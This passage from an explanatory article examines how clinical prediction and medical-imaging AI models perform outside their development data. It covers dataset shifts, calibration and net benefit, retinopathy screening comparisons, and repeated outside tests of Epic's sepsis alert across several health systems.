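In a population shift, the patients differ in age, general health or other characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models. The models' median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. The test patients came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar patients. A model can more easily rank a frail 85-year-old above a healthy 40-year-old than rank two 60-year-olds with similar blood pressure. Statistical adjustment for the differences between patient groups raised the median AUC to 0.68, so these differences explained about a third of the fall.

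A prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, and it changes a model's PPV. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model with the sensitivity and specificity of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the first section, would have a PPV of about 48% at the specialist centres and about 23% at the others. A prevalence shift usually worsens calibration too.

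Acquisition shift comes from differences in equipment and how staff use it. A hip-fracture model other than the Adelaide detector, trained on 17,587 X-rays, had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and unbroken hips from patients matched on age, sex and similar characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill came from information about how the hospital had taken the X-ray, which could be useless at a hospital with other scanners and practices. Van Calster and colleagues point out that better equipment can also make a model perform worse, because the model has adapted to the old measurements.

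Annotation shift is a change in how reference labels are assigned. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. If the radiologists at a new hospital call pneumonia more readily than those who labelled the training data, the model's measured sensitivity and specificity will change even though its outputs have not.

In a manifestation shift, the disease itself looks different. Lee and colleagues tested their seven programs on patients from Seattle and Atlanta. Among examinations that showed diabetic eye disease, 21% in Atlanta showed one of the two most advanced stages, compared with 4% in Seattle. Advanced disease is easier to see, so the same program can have higher sensitivity in Atlanta without being better at finding early disease.

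### Calibration and net benefit

A shift can ruin a model's risk estimates without affecting its AUC. To measure calibration, evaluators fit this equation to the new patients:

$$\text{logit}(P) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\text{predicted risk})$$

Here *P* is the actual risk, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Perfect calibration gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. To check whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, evaluators usually estimate the intercept again with the slope fixed at 1. A negative intercept then means that the predicted risks are too high.

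The observed-to-expected ratio is a simpler measure that divides the number of events that occurred by the sum of the predicted risks. A value below 1 also means that the model overestimates risk. In this invented example, a model that was perfectly calibrated at its original hospital assigns each of 1,000 patients at a new hospital one of three predicted risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed rate |
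|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 | 56 | 20 | 3.6% |
| 25% | 300 | 75 | 30 | 10% |
| 50% | 140 | 70 | 35 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 201 | 85 | 8.5% |

The observed-to-expected ratio is 85/201, or 0.42. The slope is 1 and the intercept is −1.10, so every patient's true odds are a third of the predicted odds. But patients with higher scores still have higher risks, and the AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.71 at the original hospital with the same mix of predictions. Someone who looked only at the AUC would not see that the model overestimates risk at the new hospital.

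Net benefit measures what the error does to decisions:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. If doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least 20%, they accept up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the formula counts a false positive as a quarter of a true positive. At the new hospital, the model flags 440 patients, of whom 65 have the event and 375 do not. Its net benefit is 0.065 − 0.375 × 0.25, or −0.029. Treating nobody would give a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would be better off without the model.

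The hospital can easily correct this by subtracting 1.10 from the logit of every prediction. Only the 140 patients in the highest group then stay above 20%, and the net benefit rises to +0.009. For comparison, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.443 among 894 women at the 10% threshold, while advanced surgery for all of them would have given 0.428.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, went wrong in much the same way. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% but deaths had fallen to 2.8%, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.37. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. A surgeon who trusted the predictions in 2011 might have refused to operate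 on someone who would very probably have survived.

The size of the error also varies from hospital to hospital. When researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, the average observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65 and the average slope was 0.50. They expected the ratio in a new group to fall between 0.23 and 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model might see anywhere from less than a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice the predicted number.

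### How far models fall outside

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical images, from studies published between 2015 and April 2021. Of these, 81% did worse on outside data than in the developers' own tests. Scores, mostly measured as AUC, fell by at least 0.05 for about half of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for a quarter. The 81% includes trivial losses. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, performance changed little in either direction for 46.5% of the algorithms and improved by 0.05 or more for nearly 5%.

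Yu and colleagues found no study feature that explained which algorithms would perform worse on outside data. Some of the changes in performance must be due to chance, because the outside datasets were generally smaller. Only three studies collected any of their data prospectively, and researchers whose algorithm failed badly elsewhere may never have published the result.

Newer reviews also report mixed results. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists models based on brain scans that kept their accuracy at another hospital, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer After Neoadjuvant Therapy* reports that the average sensitivity of models predicting how oesophageal cancer will respond to treatment was only slightly lower in external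 tests (73%) than in internal ones (77%). But internal AUCs rose slowly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones fell, so at least in this field, progress on the developers' own data has not carried over to other hospitals.

For products already on sale, the most useful analysis is by Patel and colleagues, who compared Epic's published figures with independent results. They found 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. The table leaves out Epic's sepsis alert, which also fell short and is covered in the next section.

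| What Epic's model predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled outside AUC | Range of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the readmission model underperforms because its pooled confidence interval, 0.68 to 0.73, does not overlap with Epic's, 0.73 to 0.74, but as printed, both intervals include 0.73. The pooled figure also includes the outpatients on antibiotics, a group of cancer patients and a hospital in Switzerland. The other four results, from general inpatients at Duke and in Denver, have a simple average of 0.73, the same as Epic reported. The model seems to perform about as well as Epic reported on the patients it most obviously suits, and worse on others.

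That excuse doesn't work for the model that predicts death within a year. Its best AUC in outside tests, 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or older, is still well below Epic's 0.89. The other two studies tested it on cancer patients, who are more alike, so a lower AUC would be expected. A threshold also means little by itself. At a score of 45, the model had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, but 23% and 98% among the older people.

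The deterioration model's average AUC matches Epic's figure, but in one study its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. A hospital considering the model would learn more from that range than from the average. Patel and colleagues could not compare calibration because most of the studies had not reported it.

### What a validation study should report

Three checklists are meant to prevent such omissions. TRIPOD+AI has 27 items for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Under it, authors should describe where the patients came from, how they measured the inputs and the outcome, how they handled missing data, and why they chose their sample size. They should also report both calibration and AUC, check performance in relevant patient groups, and state whether other researchers can obtain the model and code.

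STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as those on the hip detector. Researchers who follow it report whether they set the threshold in advance, how they assembled and divided the data, whether the people assigning the reference labels had seen the software's output, and which patients dropped out.

PROBAST+AI is for people reading finished studies. It covers four areas (participants, inputs, outcome and analysis), with separate questions for building a model and for testing one. Readers judge the risk that the result is biased and, separately, whether it applies to their own patients. These two judgments are easy to confuse. Patel and colleagues, who used the original PROBAST, counted the Swiss readmission study as a bias concern because Swiss patients differ from American ones. That difference is a reason not to rely on the study in Ohio, but it doesn't make the result wrong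 for Switzerland.

Authors often leave out items on the reporting checklists. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models for outcomes of peritoneal dialysis-related peritonitis* covers seven models that predict outcomes of a serious infection in dialysis patients, and calibration slope and intercept were not completely reported for any of them. Even when authors report everything, the model may still be useless.

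### Rival products on the same photographs

It is hard to tell which product is best by comparing results from separate studies, because each study has its own patients and labels. Researchers in diabetic eye screening have avoided this problem by testing rival systems on the same photographs, which the companies had never seen. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy) and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes have the backs of their eyes photographed regularly. Human graders then decide who needs to see a specialist.

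Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, and five submitted a total of seven algorithms, all of which were in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval. They ran the algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original human grades.

The human grades were imperfect too, so the specialists' regrading of 735 examinations gives a fairer comparison. By that standard the original graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Only one algorithm was statistically indistinguishable from them on both measures. Two others were more sensitive, at 93%, but raised more false alarms. (The published 95% confidence intervals for these figures are too narrow. They extend only one standard error either side, calculated as if all 735 examinations counted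 towards both measures.)

In the worst result, one algorithm missed 26% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, while the human graders missed none in gradable photographs. The published figures imply 11 misses in 43 cases, so the true rate could be from about 15% to 40%. Even the low end is alarming for a disease that blinds people. Lee and colleagues had promised the companies anonymity, so no hospital can tell from the paper whether it uses this algorithm.

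PPV ranged from 42% to 63% in Seattle but only from 25% to 39% in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues suggest that prevalence played a part, citing retinopathy rates of 30% in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta, but those rates include photographs too poor to grade, which the study counted as a reason for referral. Without them, the graders found retinopathy in 13.7% of Seattle examinations and 12.3% of Atlanta ones. Atlanta staff dilated every patient's pupils and retook poor pictures, and 2.5% of examinations were ungradable. In Seattle, where staff did not routinely dilate pupils, 16% were ungradable. Most of the gap between the 30% and 15% rates was therefore an acquisition shift, a difference in how the photographs were taken, which a hospital could reduce with eye drops and training.

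*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison in North East London and names the products. The researchers wanted to know whether software could do the first sorting, so that human graders would see only the flagged examinations. Eight of 25 invited companies took part. The researchers processed 202,886 examinations from 2021 and 2022 on a secure server and withheld the human grades from the companies.

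| System | Sensitivity for disease needing referral | Flagged among patients not needing referral | Flagged among all examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

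Some of these products are clearly worse choices than others at the thresholds tested. DRISTi and Remidio found almost the same share of disease, but DRISTi flagged more than twice as many patients who did not need referral. Choosing between EyeArt and MONA is harder, because EyeArt missed far less disease but MONA would cut the graders' work by 77%. Two of the eight products fell below the 85% sensitivity that the English programme expects of human graders.

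Most of the missed disease was mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. Every system had a sensitivity of at least 95.8% for proliferative retinopathy. Among 18,887 examinations of people who had good eyesight but disease needing referral, each system missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent referral. The true numbers may be a little higher, because a second grader checked only 10% of the examinations that the first had passed as clear. If the first grader and the software both overlooked the disease, the study would usually have counted the patient as healthy.

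The London results are also encouraging across ethnic groups. About 39% of the examinations were of South Asian patients, 32% of White patients and 17% of Black patients. For the more advanced stages of disease, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Some gaps were wider when milder disease was included. Retmarker detected 87.6% of the disease needing referral in White patients and 80.3% in Black patients, while EyeArt detected 97.8% and 98.5%. Eye pigment can affect the photographs, but it evidently need not make a system less sensitive.

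The systems did much better in London than in the American study, but the tasks were different. Veterans Affairs refers patients with any retinopathy, even a single tiny bleed, whereas England usually refers only those with more advanced disease or damage near the centre of the retina. London staff also dilated patients' pupils, and the software tested there was newer. In both studies most of the invited companies did not take part, possibly because they feared a bad result, so the products on the market may be worse on average than those tested.

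### Can local validation replace external validation?

Because results vary so much, Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "validated". Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so a single study shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time. Even a model that had done well at dozens of hospitals could fail at the next. They object to journals that demand one external validation in every paper on a new model, since researchers can pick a hospital where it happens to work. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for use.

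Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own past patients, run it silently on current ones, adjust it if necessary and repeat the tests for as long as it is in use. Their main argument concerns models whose inputs depend on how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They see no reason to expect such a model to work equally well everywhere, and therefore little point in testing whether it does. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible.

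They also say that local validation can measure whether a model is useful, since this depends on what local staff do with its output. It can do so only after the hospital has switched the model on. Tests on old records and silent trials measure accuracy but not usefulness, because nobody acts on the output.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend local validation before a hospital uses a model, and monitoring afterwards. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, also argue for local evaluation. The two groups disagree over whether a hospital also needs results from elsewhere, and there are good reasons to think it does.

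A hospital may have too few patients to test a model locally. Among 21,797 screening examinations in Seattle over 12 years, human graders found 22 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage. That is too few for even a large hospital system like this to measure how often an algorithm misses the condition. It would have needed roughly five times as many cases to reach the lower end of the rule of thumb. Adjusting a model to local patients can also take a lot of data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits for the second version of its sepsis model, which is more than many small hospitals have.

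Outside tests also help hospitals choose a product. A hospital can't run eight systems for a year to see which is best, but it can use the London comparison to pick two or three to start with. Outside researchers also have less reason to judge a product favorably than a hospital that has just bought it. And if every hospital retrains its own copy, each ends up with a slightly different model, so a failure found at one may be weak evidence about the others.

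A hospital still can't set its threshold using results from elsewhere, as the hip detector's results at Stanford show. It makes sense to use external studies first, to reject weak products and see how widely the rest vary, and then test the chosen product locally at a fixed threshold and check its calibration. A hospital with too few cases for a firm answer can pool them with similar hospitals or wait until it has more before relying on the system.

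## Repeated outside tests of the Epic sepsis alert

Epic's sepsis alert may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Outside researchers have tested it many times, reporting AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Epic released a better version in 2022, which explains part of this range. Much of the rest comes from the researchers' choices about which patients to include, how to define sepsis and which of a patient's scores to count.

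### How the alert works

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the patient's organs. It affects about 1.7 million adults in the United States each year, and about one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Common symptoms are fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count, which also occur in other conditions (National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*). Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

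Epic's software gives every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff receive an alert.

Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the sum into a score. Epic fitted the weights to 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hospitals everywhere used the same weights.

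Version 2 is a series of small decision trees, like eCARTv5. A hospital can retrain it on its own records, which is often called tuning. Epic also trained it on a clinical definition, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. A patient meets Sepsis-3 when doctors have ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure, has risen by at least two points. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to Epic figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

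### Version 1 in Michigan, and Epic's reply

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

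Most of the 843 patients received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one patient for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It objected that the researchers had not tuned the system as a hospital would before using it. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients. Epic told MedCity News (2021) that hospital administrators can see the model's full formula, and cited a Colorado study in which the model was more accurate than the hospitals' existing early warning score.

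The point about the threshold is weak because 6 lies within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms, but it would also have found fewer cases, and the alert found only a third of them at 6. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. The Colorado result does not contradict the Michigan one, since a model with an AUC of 0.63 can still beat a worse score.

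In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributed the gap to Epic's use of a different definition of sepsis and said the company's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis and learns nothing from the cases they miss. The Michigan team used a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also accepted diagnosis codes, but only when the patient's record showed signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other.

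### Scores before and after doctors act

Doctors who suspect sepsis often order antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted on that suspicion. An alert at that point may be accurate, but it doesn't help the doctor.

To measure this effect, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score from a chosen period and then shortened the period.

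| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order for fluids, antibiotics, lactate or cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same software, tested on the same patients, looks very good in the top row and useless in the bottom row. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, a doctor placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

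Part of the fall occurs because a hospital knows less about a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so dependence on doctors' behaviour may account for less than half of the fall in Epic's AUC.

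The method probably also helps explain the value of 0.47. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours. A patient without sepsis therefore had many more scores, and more chances of a high one, unless a doctor placed one of the four orders.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported late alerts, in a study of 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The median lead time was 0 minutes, because half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset. The software was not solely to blame, because the alert popped up only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart, and a high score could go unseen until then.

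Of the Houston alerts, 7.6% were correct if sepsis had to begin within six hours, and 31.4% if it could occur at any time during the stay. The reported six-hour sensitivity of 14.7% is too high because it leaves out 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but more than six hours apart. If these count as misses, sensitivity falls to 10%. The paper also gives two different counts of alerts in the six hours before sepsis, 550 and 1,126, so the exact timing is uncertain.

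Version 1 performed worse at some hospitals than at others. Lyons and colleagues compared its performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, but sepsis is also rarer there, which lowers the positive predictive value.

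### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits that ended without admission. Each health system had tuned the model on its own records. To compare the tuned models, the researchers found the threshold at which each one detected 60% of its system's sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
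|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A threshold that suits one hospital can fail at another, as with the hip detector at Stanford. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was less than a third as common there as at Oregon, so its alerts were correct less often.

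The last row makes the 60% sensitivity look less impressive. Epic advises against relying on version 2 in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. Counting them as cases the software did not flag lowers its sensitivity to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Many of these patients may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital manager who sees only the 60% figure would not know that it excludes nearly a third of Michigan's cases.

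Version 2 still outperformed version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, in all four systems at every threshold. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. These figures allow a fairer comparison than the AUC of 0.63 from 2021, which came from hospitalised patients only. The test somewhat favoured version 2, because the hospitals had tuned it and it was trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Its alerts were also live and could have influenced the orders used to define sepsis, although sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch.

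The scores from before doctors act improved the most. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases the model caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

Dutta and colleagues tested a tuned version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and likewise found little or no loss when they stopped counting at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude in their discussion that there was no significant loss, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

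A warning before the official onset of sepsis can still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The median warning times at Emory and MetroHealth were shorter. The study used only eight cases, though, and sepsis is easier to spot in a prepared description than on a busy ward.

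### Counting patients or counting scores

A patient who stays for three days receives almost 300 scores, so researchers must decide how to turn them into a result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways for the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. The researchers ran version 2 silently and without tuning, using a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

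In the patient-level analysis, each hospitalisation counted once. The researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%.

In the prediction-level analysis, the researchers repeated the test every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. Averaged over the stay, the AUC was only 0.62 and the PPV about 4%.

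PPV converts easily into a number that nurses will recognise. Of every 100 alerts, 100 × PPV are true and 100 × (1 − PPV) are false, so

$$\text{false alerts per true alert} = \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

At the patient level this gives 0.855/0.145, or about 6. At the prediction level it gives 0.96/0.04, or 24.

Suppose a patient scores 30 on arrival, drops to 10 for two days, and then scores 28 an hour before developing sepsis. The patient-level analysis records one success and ignores the false alarm on arrival, while the prediction-level analysis counts both. Length of stay also affects the results. Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the software little time to raise a false alarm. The patient-level analysis includes easy comparisons, such as between a patient with sepsis and someone who went home with a sprained ankle, whereas the prediction-level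 analysis compares hourly scores from people still in hospital, most of whom are ill.

At the prediction level, the four systems had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, higher than at Tufts. Tuning may explain some of the difference, but the AUCs were also calculated differently. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. The other researchers appear to have pooled the scores from all hours, which also raises the AUC of a model that scores patients higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Emory had a higher AUC than Oregon (0.90 to 0.85) when each encounter counted once, but a lower one (0.76 to 0.79) when every score counted and sepsis could occur at any time before discharge.

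The figure a hospital needs depends on how its staff use the alert. If an alert puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, staff in the four systems would assess four to eight alerts for each one followed by sepsis. If every high score interrupts a nurse, who must decide whether the patient is about to develop sepsis, nurses would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

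Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute the alert just when sepsis is approaching. That could well happen, but 0.53 may overstate the damage. If an alert fires six hours before sepsis and the muted hours count as hours without a warning, they lower the AUC even though staff have already been warned about the patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

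The number of alerts can also change when the software hasn't. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, version 1's alerts jumped across 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a set of rules to medical records. Dutta and colleagues ran the tuned model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and scored the same predictions against three sets of rules.

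| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | PPV at a balanced threshold | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The alert has its highest AUC and longest warning time under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its highest PPV under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many cases meet that definition. A vendor and a critic could both quote this study accurately, the vendor citing an AUC of 0.94 and the critic a PPV of 5.9%.

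The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times. In this study, Sepsis-3 onset was the first culture or antibiotic, while SEP-1 onset depended on signs of inflammation and organ failure. Ostermayer and colleagues also used Sepsis-3, but they set the onset at the rise in the organ-failure score. Comparing lead times between studies is therefore risky.

A more serious flaw is that Sepsis-3 and the CDC definition both require doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as not having had it. If the software flags such a patient, the study records a false alarm. These patients would benefit most from an alert, but most of the version 2 results cannot show whether the software finds them.

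### Results by age, race and ward

Age made the largest difference at Tufts. Among patients under 34, the AUC was 0.87, slightly above the overall figure, but at the threshold of 25 the software found only 35% of sepsis cases. This group had 54 cases, so the true sensitivity could be from about 24% to 49%. Among patients over 69, the same threshold found 67% of cases but also flagged 32% of patients without sepsis. A lower threshold for younger patients might help, since the model usually scores those with sepsis above those without it.

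Differences by race were smaller. At Tufts, sensitivity was 63% in White patients, 60% in Black patients and 59% in Asian patients. The AUC was somewhat higher for Black patients than for White patients at both Tufts and Mass General Brigham. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no large gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from differences in sepsis rates. In Houston, where 59% of the patients were Hispanic and 26% Black, Ostermayer and colleagues attributed part of version 1's poor performance to racial differences. Their published table cannot support that explanation because it reports only how often each group had sepsis, not how accurate the alert was in each group.

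The alert's performance also varied by hospital setting. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. For whole encounters, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis.

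### Does the alert save lives?

The four-system study did not measure the alert's effect on deaths. Responding to the results published by Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other hospitals using the same model had seen 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

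The 44% comes from Cull and colleagues (2023), who compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues call it the only study to show a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model, but they doubt the result because the study used billing codes to identify sepsis. An alert makes staff look harder for sepsis, so they may record more mild cases. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die in the period before the alert is introduced. In the period after, staff record 70 additional mild cases, and one of those patients dies. Deaths rise to 21 among 170 patients, but the odds of death fall from 20/80 to 21/149, or by 44%. Recorded cases would have to rise a lot to explain the whole effect this way, but a smaller rise could explain part of it.

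Evidence is mixed on whether the alert leads to earlier antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in how soon patients with sepsis received them. Even where antibiotics come sooner, the hospital still has to show that more patients survive.

A randomised trial could settle whether the alert reduces deaths, but it would have to be very large. If 10% of patients with sepsis die, a trial would need roughly 13,500 such patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%. The four health systems together recorded 7,401 patients with sepsis.

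## Testing whether a system fails particular patient groups

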